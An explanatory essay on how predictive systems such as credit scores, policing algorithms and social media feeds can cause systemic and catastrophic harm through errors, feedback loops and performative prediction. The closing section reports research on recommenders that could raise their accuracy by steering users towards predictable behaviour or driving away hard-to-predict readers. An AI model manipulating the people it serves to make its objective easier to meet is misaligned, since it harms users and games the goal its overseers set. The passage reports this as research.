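# How predictive technologies could produce systemic and catastrophic risks

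## What predictive technologies do, and what the levels of risk mean

Predictive technologies are systems that estimate an unknown or future fact from data so that someone or something can act on the estimate. A credit score estimates whether a borrower will repay, a weather model whether it will rain tomorrow, and a video feed which clip a viewer will watch to the end. Some are points tables that a clerk could add up by hand, and others are large neural networks. Ordinary institutions already use them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges see a risk score when they decide whom to release before trial.

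Most of the harm that such systems do comes from plain errors, such as a wrong refusal or a missed illness. The larger worry is that even fairly good predictions could do damage because so many people and institutions act on them. Judging that worry requires knowing how data is turned into decisions, and what people mean by "systemic", "catastrophic" and "existential", which they often use loosely.

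### From old loans to new ones

A loan application shows the steps well. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?* defines a credit score as a prediction of a person's credit behaviour based on the information in their credit reports. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how lenders build one. It is a chapter on credit cards in a manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, and its text dates from 2007.

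To build the model, the lender starts with a sample of past accounts and applications. It normally includes at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the lender rejected. The lender decides what counts as "badly", which for borrowers with good credit records is usually a payment 90 days late. The model therefore predicts a proxy for creditworthiness that the lender chose, and another lender may have chosen a different one.

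Modellers then look for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad. They may begin with hundreds and keep only a few, such as past repayment, current debts and time with the same employer. Each of the applicant's answers earns points, which add up to the score. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses X for the applicant's attributes and y = 1 for default. The scorecard f(X) approximates P(y = 1 | X), the probability of default given those attributes.

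To use a credit score in lending decisions, a bank has to choose a cut-off. FICO scores, the best known in the United States, run in their classic form from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. The bank converts these ranks into probabilities by comparing scores with the default rates that followed. It then sets the cut-off by weighing extra revenue against extra losses. If a repaid loan earns $500, a default costs $4,500, and p is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 500 exceeds p × 4,500, so the bank should lend when p is below 10%. Changing either dollar figure moves the cut-off, even if the applicants are the same.

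In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies credit scores. Banks formally decide whether to lend, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that an insufficient SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court therefore treated the scoring itself as an automated decision wherever a bank "draws strongly" on the result. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), adds that the law permits scoring only under certain conditions. The court's reasoning is also useful outside EU law. An automated decision system is one whose score or rule settles, or largely settles, a decision about a person or case, regardless of who formally makes it.

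The loan then becomes data for the next model, but the bank learns only whether the people it accepted repaid, not what the people it refused would have done. Kozodoi and colleagues call this sampling bias, and it distorts both the training and the testing of a model. The accepted applicants are the ones the old model rated safest, so a test on them overstates how well the new model will do on all applicants. Lenders try to correct for this by guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. Lending to them just to find out would cost too much, as the FDIC notes. Kozodoi and colleagues could check the guesses because they had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. Reject inference improved the scorecard only modestly. Correcting the test helped more, with a profit gain of about 8% when the lender used the corrected figures to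 choose how many applicants to accept.

### The same steps elsewhere

A recommendation system is software that ranks items by how it predicts a person will respond to them. It uses past clicks and viewing times to score each item for each viewer. It usually shows as many of the top-ranked items as fit on the screen, rather than every item above a set score, and the viewer doesn't see the rest. New data arrive within seconds, but they have the same gap as the bank's data, since nobody can click on a video that the system never showed.

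Forecasting tools predict a quantity or an event, such as rainfall or next month's sales, and leave people to decide what to do. The people using the forecast also set the threshold for acting on it. A town might plan to evacuate, for example, if the chance of a flood passes 30%. Unlike the bank, a weather service can check every forecast for mistakes, because it sees whether it rained no matter what it predicted.

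Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices use automated decision systems much as the bank does, though the amount of human discretion after the score varies. Liu and colleagues argue that accurate predictions do little to guarantee good outcomes several steps later, and the results they collect are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had weak effects or none. In a pilot with employment services, caseworkers largely ignored the programmes that the software recommended.

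Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) take a harsher view in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They argue that decision systems which optimise predictive accuracy share flaws that technical fixes rarely cure, and that people should presume any such system illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. The Georgia result is in some tension with such a general conclusion, though a long randomised trial is more justification than most developers offer.

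### Why accurate systems get so much wrong

A false positive flags someone who should not be flagged, and a false negative misses someone who should be. For a model that predicts default, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. The bank loses money on every false negative but never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. Moving the cut-off score reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and no cut-off eliminates both unless the scores perfectly separate people who would repay from people who would default.

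How many flags are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the predicted event is in the whole population before anyone scores an individual. Take 10 million people who include 100 real offenders, and a test that is 99% accurate on offenders and on everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 offenders. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 innocent people, which comes to 99,999. Roughly one flag in 1,000 is right. As a formula:

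P(offender | flag) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

Most of the test's flags are wrong because offenders are rare, not because the test has malfunctioned. If one person in ten were an offender, about 92% of the same test's flags would be right. At the original base rate, the test could flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000 for even half its flags to be right.

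*How to Not Catch Terrorists* (2007), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, used this arithmetic to argue against automated searches for terrorist plots. It compared them with card companies' fraud checks, where a false alarm leads to a phone call that cardholders don't much mind. The argument is weaker when the second check is cheap and harmless. The flagged group in the example contains offenders at about 100 times the ordinary rate, so the test could then serve as a first screen. If everyone flagged were arrested instead, about 100,000 of them would be innocent.

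Real systems often fall well short of 99%. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Random alerts on 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model's 33% is only a modest improvement. Other sepsis tools have done better, and before-and-after comparisons of one of them indicate lower mortality.

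These error rates hold only while the cases a model is applied to resemble those it was trained on. A change that makes them differ is called distribution shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on checking credit models, separates two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes. For example, a bank starts lending to students, and its model receives far more short credit histories than before. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(y | X), changes, so that after a factory closes, the same income and debts carry a higher risk than they used to. More data on students may fix the first problem, but after concept drift the old records no longer show how inputs relate to risk.

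Concept drift can be hard to spot. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes how a model can keep ranking applicants in nearly the same order while the real default rate behind each score shifts. A cut-off that once meant a 10% risk might now mean 15%, and checking only the ranking would not reveal the change. A score that predicts risk over 24 months may also take 24 months to disprove. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, lists model failure through data drift among the problems that need more research.

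Shift also happens across places. Many public bodies lack the data or staff to build a model, so they buy one that a vendor developed on a different population, and the vendor's accuracy figures may be a poor guide to how well the model works on their own. Sometimes the prediction also changes the behaviour it was meant to predict.

### Systemic, catastrophic, existential

The errors described so far are separate from one another. Systemic risk is the risk that connections between parts of a system turn local failures into failure of the whole. The idea comes from finance, where the usual examples are the bank runs of the 1930s and the 2008 crisis. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and identify four dimensions. The harm reaches a large part of the system.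 It is collective, meaning that an institution or a social function can break down in a way that adding up individual losses would miss. It may be irreversible. It also spreads through interactions too complex to predict fully.

They then sort AI systemic risks into four levels:

1. Single-model: many users adopt one model or platform, and its failure reaches all of them. A leading language model with biased outputs could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
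2. Multi-model: several models fail together, for instance because their builders used similar data or designs. Trading models that herd under stress can amplify market swings.
3. Model-platform integration: AI inside a large platform creates feedback loops or spreads harmful behaviour. Recommendation algorithms that chase engagement may create echo chambers and erode public debate.
4. Model-institution integration: AI becomes part of how governments, financial institutions or police make high-stakes decisions. Predictive policing can carry old biases into the choice of where to send officers.

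A single case can belong to more than one level. Many banks share the same SCHUFA scoring model, and the score is also built into how they make decisions. The FICO models at the three big US credit bureaus look more like the second level, since their developers built them separately but meant them to agree.

Hacker and colleagues treat a grave error, such as ChatGPT falsely connecting a Norwegian man to child murder, as an individual harm rather than a systemic one as long as such errors are exceptional. But they classify all three broad categories to which they apply their framework (large-scale discrimination, AI-generated falsehoods and environmental damage) as systemic, so it is hard to tell which widespread harm would not qualify. Their criticism of the EU's AI Act is more persuasive. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models and presumes that a model has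 the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A credit scorecard uses a tiny fraction of that, but it could still pose a systemic risk if half a country's lenders rely on it.

"Systemic" describes how a harm spreads, while "catastrophic" describes how severe it is. A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a national or global scale from which humanity could still recover. If a shared credit score went wrong for a month and forty banks turned away thousands of sound applicants, the failure would be systemic because one fault affected all the banks that used the score. It would not be catastrophic, because the scoring company could fix the fault and the country would continue to function, although some people would lose the house they wanted. A harm can also be catastrophic without being systemic. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, an ordinary catastrophe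 in the terms of *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), was caused by an earthquake and killed people without a chain of institutional failures.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, gives examples of such a loss that leave survivors: a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. Both count as existential because the loss is permanent, though people living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it would last. Writers disagree about how broadly to define the term.

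Researchers have described four ways predictive technologies could cause harm on these scales. The first is dependence, in which people and institutions lose the skill or staff to decide without predictions and have nothing to fall back on when the predictions fail. The second is concentration, in which a few firms or governments come to control the data and models that everyone else relies on. The third is surveillance, which grows because better predictions need more data about people, and a state that holds the data can use it to find its opponents early. The fourth is cascading failure, in which one system acts on another's wrong output and passes the error on faster than anyone can stop it.

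## How a prediction can change the outcome it predicts

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument that people act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their actions alter the economy and make the forecast wrong.

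Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, writing about prices, that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year. Let p be the published forecast and y = R(p) the outcome that follows from publishing it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. At least one such forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Because the outcome is always between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is zero or higher at p = 0 and zero or lower at p = 1. Without jumps, it must equal zero for some p.

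Suppose a newspaper publishes a weekly forecast, p, of the share of a bank's depositors who will withdraw their money, and the share who do is y = 0.2 + 0.5p. A fifth of depositors withdraw whatever the forecast, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the forecast frightens another 5% of depositors into withdrawing. A forecast of 0 therefore leads to withdrawals of 0.2. If the newspaper uses each week's result as its next forecast, withdrawals rise to 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375, and eventually settle at 0.4. They also settle at 0.4 if the first forecast is 1.

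If the depositors are more nervous, so that y = 1.5p − 0.2, cut off at 0 and 1, a forecast of 0.4 still comes true, but any other forecast's distance from 0.4 grows by half each week until it reaches a cutoff. A forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.55, 0.625, 0.74, 0.91 and then 1, and the bank fails. A forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.25, 0.175, 0.06 and then 0. The final forecasts also come true, with everyone withdrawing at 1 and nobody at 0.

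The 1954 result guarantees only that some forecast comes true. There may be several such forecasts, and trial and error may lead to one with a terrible outcome. A newspaper that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open, and the same would be true of a very capable AI system whose forecasts everyone believed.

### Retraining on data that the model helped to make

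*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought this problem into machine learning. A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Its main example is a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The 1954 papers dealt with one public forecast, while in this setting a model makes a separate prediction for each person.

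The theory needs a little notation. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a penalty for prediction errors, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from putting model θ to use. There are then two ways for a model to be best:

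- A stable model θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ. It looks optimal on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back.
- An optimal model θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ. It has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues give a biased coin example whose mathematics also applies to loans. Suppose that when a lender predicts a 50% default risk for everyone, 70% of a risky group and 30% of a safe group default. The lender charges more interest when predicted risk is higher, which makes default more likely. For every 10 points that a prediction moves away from 50%, the real default rate moves 2 points in the same direction. A model trained on these records predicts 70% for the risky group, and 74% then default. Repeated retraining moves the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and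 eventually to 75%, where the model is stable because exactly 75% default. By symmetry, the prediction for the safe group settles at 25%.

The lender could get a lower loss by exaggerating. If it predicts 83.3% for the risky group and 16.7% for the safe one, the real rates become 76.7% and 23.3%. Both predictions are now off by nearly 7 points. Yet the average squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the borrowers' behaviour has become easier to guess. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss in a way that shows where the gain comes from. If φ is the model already in use, then

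Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)))

A model can reduce the first term by learning more about people as they are. It can reduce the second by steering, which means changing people's behaviour to make its predictions more successful. When the lender moves from 75% to 83.3%, the first term rises by about 0.007 and steering lowers the second by about 0.011. A firm's ability to steer depends on its performative power, the largest average change in people's data that it can cause by changing its algorithm.

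In practice, firms respond to drifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

If the model's parameters move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times as much, where ε is the sensitivity. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large γ means the loss is shaped like a steep-sided bowl with one clear lowest point. After k rounds of retraining, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times what it was at the start. For a forecast judged by squared error, β equals γ, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. The calmer bank meets it with an ε of 0.5, and its error halves every week, but the nervous bank has an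 ε of 1.5 and does not.

Retraining may never settle if any one of these assumptions fails. If the loss is linear, γ is zero and the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Retraining can then switch between the two ends forever, no matter how weakly people react. If no β limits the slope, a tiny change in the data can move the best model a long way. And if ε is at least γ/β, each new model can change the data as much as retraining corrects for.

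If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no stable model. Suppose the central bank guarantees all deposits as soon as the newspaper's published forecast of withdrawals reaches 0.5. Everyone withdraws when the forecast is below 0.5, and nobody does when it is 0.5 or higher. No forecast the newspaper could publish would come true, and if it revises each forecast to match the last outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1.

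Such jumps matter because schools, banks and hospitals often act on cut-offs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by having the forecaster choose among several models at random. A "no-regret" learning method is one whose average loss ends up close to that of the best single model in hindsight, and any such method produces a stable mixture of models, however people respond. In the central bank example, the newspaper could toss a coin each week to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. Everyone would withdraw in about half the weeks and nobody in the other half, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on that record.

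Every one of those forecasts would still be badly wrong. Farina and Perdomo say their result helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. The methods prevent them only in the sense that the forecaster ends up with no reason to switch, which is also the case when a forecast of 1 empties the bank every time.

Recent surveys suggest that researchers understand stability much better than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a developer can check stability on current data by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, the developer would need to know how people would have reacted to models that nobody has used. If people react only weakly, being unable to check optimality may not matter much, since Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models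 lie close together under fairly strict conditions. Without those conditions, they can be far apart. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, warn that retraining can even lead to a stable model with the highest loss of any possible model.

### When the evidence agrees with a harmful model

Developers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. If a prediction helped to cause what happened, they learn little from the check. Fybish and Susnjak use the example of hospital models that predict death. In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, 60 would die even with full treatment. A model predicts that 95 will die, doctors switch those 95 to comfort care, and all 95 die. The model looks accurate, though 35 people died because of its prediction, and a model retrained on the new records will make the same prediction again.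 Fybish and Susnjak also cite medical research in which self-fulfilling expectations about resuscitation affected survival.

Mistakes are even harder to find when the decision prevents the outcome from happening. Just as the bank lacks data on the applicants it refused, an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Suppose an employer's first model, trained on a handful of records, wrongly rates graduates of one college as poor workers. The employer hires none of them, so even after a thousand other hires, its data contain nothing to contradict the rating. If the model had rated the same graduates too highly, the employer would have hired some, noticed the problem and corrected it. Retraining therefore tends to correct undeserved acceptances but not undeserved rejections. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points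 to the same gap in predictions of reoffending, since only people released from prison can show whether they would reoffend.

A lender can have both problems, because its interest rates also affect the outcomes of the people it accepts. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the lender might account for this effect by predicting default at each possible interest rate. To learn about the people it refuses, it would still have to approve some applicants it would normally reject based on the model. This is expensive, but a bank can estimate the cost. A hospital would have to withhold a recommended treatment from some patients to collect data, which is much harder to defend.

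### Patrols and crime records

Most of the evidence on feedback loops in policing comes from simulations. The best-known one, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), used the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product that recommends where police should patrol. The algorithm is adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. It assigns each small square of a city a background rate of crime, and every recorded crime adds an increase that fades over the following days. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

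According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum and Isaac used 2010 drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to predict drug crime for each day of 2011. To measure drug crime without relying on police data, they applied a national health survey on drug use to a synthetic population of Oakland and estimated how many drug users lived in each 150-by-150-metre square.

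Estimated drug use was spread across most of Oakland, but the police records clustered around West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white and low-income neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols to mostly the same areas. Isaac (2018) reports in *Human in the Loop* that Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and other groups at about 1.5 times the white rate.

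So far, the model has only reproduced the patterns in its data. Lum wrote in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the software learns how police record crime rather than where crime happens. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac added a 20% chance that police would discover extra crime in a targeted square on a given day. When these discoveries were fed back into the records, the predicted odds of crime in the targeted squares rose further and further above those elsewhere.

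The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent studies are rare because the companies don't release their data. Critics have also objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum answers both of these objections in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, which makes home addresses a reasonable guide. She adds that the feedback result would hold even if their map of drug use were wrong. She is right, but the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how strong the feedback loop is in a real city.

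Ensign and colleagues worked out how far such a loop could go. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds a coloured ball for each recorded crime. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls, and λ_A and λ_B the true crime rates. The chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

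n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

when it ought to be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). Past records therefore count a second time, through the choice of where to look. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area ends up with all the patrols, with probability 1. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting records and luck.

They then put Oakland figures into the model. The area with the most records began with 609 incidents, and the next began with 379. Their estimated true rates were closer, at 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending them there 100% of the time. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, reduced the error but didn't remove it. When PredPol's own algorithm was retrained daily on the previous 180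 days of records, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right figure.

The proposed correction is to leave some of the crimes officers discover out of the data. If police go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the department ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The remaining records are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B, where λ_A and λ_B are the areas' crime rates, so the patrol rates cancel out. With this filter, both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around the correct split, though PredPol's results stayed noisy. A police department could apply the filter without access to the vendor's code.

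The fix assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues accept that it may fail otherwise. This is a serious limitation because crime reporting varies a good deal between areas and types of crime. Their model also keeps crime rates constant, so patrols never deter anyone. Real patrols might prevent some of the predicted crime, which would make the prediction partly self-defeating.

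### Predictions that ought to fail

Field evidence is thinner and less clear. Public schools in Wisconsin predict each student's chance of graduating and flag those below a cut-off, who may get extra help. Students just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would suggest that the flag, or the help that followed it, changed the outcome. Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier study there, led by Perdomo, as showing such a difference, with flagged students more likely to graduate. But Liu and colleagues found that the Wisconsin evidence pointed to weak effects or none.

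The cautious reading is probably better. Farina and Perdomo mention the jump to justify a theorem that allows for discontinuous responses. A jump of any size is enough to justify that, but a school needs to know how many more students graduate.

If the help did work, students predicted to drop out would stay, and the predictions would become false. A hospital likewise hopes to prevent the readmissions it predicts by arranging follow-up care for high-risk patients. But when the care works, the predictions look wrong to the model's developer. Suppose a hospital offers follow-up care whenever a patient's predicted risk of readmission exceeds 20%, and the care cuts the risk for some patients from 30% to 10%. After a year, the hospital retrains the model on its new records. The model now gives these patients a 10% risk, so they lose their follow-up care and their readmission rate returns to 30%.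 The next round of retraining restores the care, and the cycle starts again.

The hospital can avoid this by recording who received follow-up care and predicting each patient's risk without that care. But once nearly every high-risk patient gets the care, few recent records show what happens without it, so the missing-outcome problem comes back. Public forecasts can also lose credibility when people act on them. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a pandemic forecast prompts people to limit the spread of a virus. There are then fewer cases than forecast, so people conclude that the modellers were wrong and may ignore the next warning.

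### Betting on an event and then causing it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, and the price serves as a public forecast. A contract that pays $1 and costs 10 cents implies a roughly 10% chance that the event will happen. People may react to that price just as depositors react to the newspaper. But the market also gives traders a direct financial reason to influence the event. At 10 cents each, 100,000 contracts cost $10,000 and pay $100,000 if the event happens. A trader who could cause the event for less than $90,000 would make a profit.

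A bet can also reward prevention, since someone who has bet against a factory fire gains by paying for sprinklers. Other traders limit the profit from either causing or preventing an event, because a large purchase pushes up the price and nobody can win more than the others are prepared to lose. The danger is therefore greatest when a lot of money is bet on something that one person can easily do. Swinging a national election to win a bet would be expensive and difficult, but an executive could settle a bet on whether a certain word will come up in a speech by saying it.

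## How recommendation systems shape what people see and want

A recommendation system influences the behaviour it predicts, because people can respond only to what it shows them. Critics of social media feeds tend to conflate three claims: that feeds change what people see, that they change what people think, and that they make people easier to predict. Researchers have directly observed large changes in what people see. Experiments on political opinions have had mixed results, and the evidence that feeds make people easier to predict comes almost entirely from simulations.

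### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

When a user opens a feed, the software first gathers candidates, perhaps a few hundred posts out of millions. Some come from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. A model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, for instance how likely they are to like it or reply to it and how long they would look at it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

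score = w_like × P(like) + w_reply × P(reply) + w_time × expected viewing seconds

The platform shows the posts with the highest scores first, records what the user does next, and retrains the model on those records.

People at the platform choose the weights, and their choice matters a great deal. The last three columns give the scores of three invented posts when a like and a reply each count 1, when a reply counts 10 instead, and when both count 1 and each second of viewing adds 0.01.

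| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Seconds | Likes and replies equal | Replies count 10 | Viewing time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5 | **0.22** | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| News report on the budget | 0.08 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.28 | **0.50** |
| Angry political post | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15 | 0.18 | **0.90** | 0.33 |

The predictions are the same in each case, but each set of weights puts a different post at the top. If viewing time has no weight, the angry post ranks above the photo when a reply is worth more than about 1.7 likes. The best ranking depends on what the platform wants from its users, so a more accurate model would not be enough to identify it.

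Retraining can then reinforce the choice. Suppose a reply has a weight of 10 in a post's score, and the user replies to the angry post. The model raises its predicted chance of a reply to similar posts from 8% to 9%, which raises their score from 0.90 to 1.00. The budget report is at the bottom of the feed, so, like a refused loan, it produces little new data. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe a political version of this loop, in which users engage with posts they agree with and the feed then shows them more of these posts. They call it a major hypothesis about how feeds polarise people, but say the evidence so far is mixed.

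### What reaches the screen

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked several hundred users to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%, and entertainment accounts gained even more. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while that of liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one.

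In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which means the algorithms had been showing users less of both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

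Ranking greatly changes what people see, but the direction of the change depends on the platform. X's algorithm increased political content, while Meta's reduced it. On Facebook, a chronological feed showed users less abuse but more dubious news, so it is not a neutral or healthier default.

### Whether opinions follow

Guess and colleagues found that, after three months, the changes on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' political knowledge, how far apart they were on issues, or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied posts from sources that share the user's politics. According to Piccardi and colleagues, it found no evidence that exposure to such sources affected polarisation or political attitudes.

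These null results count against the simplest account, that a feed steadily makes its users more extreme and removing it makes them less so. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that timing mattered, because someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years may already have absorbed its influence, and switching it off wouldn't undo that.

Their experiment on X therefore tested both directions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study. Among the 1,206 who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up somewhat more conservative than those who stayed put:

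- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%).
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party identification and affective polarisation didn't change. Among the 3,759 users who began on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, in line with the Meta result.

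One explanation is that users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and turning the algorithm off does not unfollow those accounts. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than for users who had never switched.

This is a plausible account of the Meta null results, though nobody has shown that it holds on Facebook. Alternatively, people who deliberately chose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey missed, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The effects also came mainly from Republicans and independents, on a platform whose ranking favoured conservative content at the time.

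In a study that later appeared in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed how often people saw hostile political posts, rather than comparing whole feeds. Their browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features, and about one post in ten did.

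The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 US users of X. For the last seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some users and added more for others, while control groups saw their normal feeds. Users rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised these ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5. The changes to the feed also shifted anger and sadness by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but these emotional effects were gone by the final survey.

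Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect on partisan feeling to about three years of change in the United States, which sounds dramatic mainly because the national trend is slow, at roughly 0.7 degrees a year. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals running from about 0.2 degrees to more than 4. Oddly, cutting exposure by 91% and raising it by only 23% had effects of about the same size, but with intervals this wide, it's hard to know whether that means anything.

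The two X experiments are compatible. A week of exposure to hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party, at least for a day or so afterwards. X's feed as a whole, which mixed such posts with a lot of entertainment, had no measurable effect on those feelings over seven weeks.

### Making users easier to predict

A feed can change opinions without benefiting from the change, but a more unsettling possibility is that training rewards a system for steering its users towards behaviour that it can predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender could raise its accuracy in this way by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or by making the interests of those who stay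 more predictable.

Training a model only to predict the next click gives it no obvious incentive to make later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues investigated whether switching to population-based training could create one. This method runs many copies of a model side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best.

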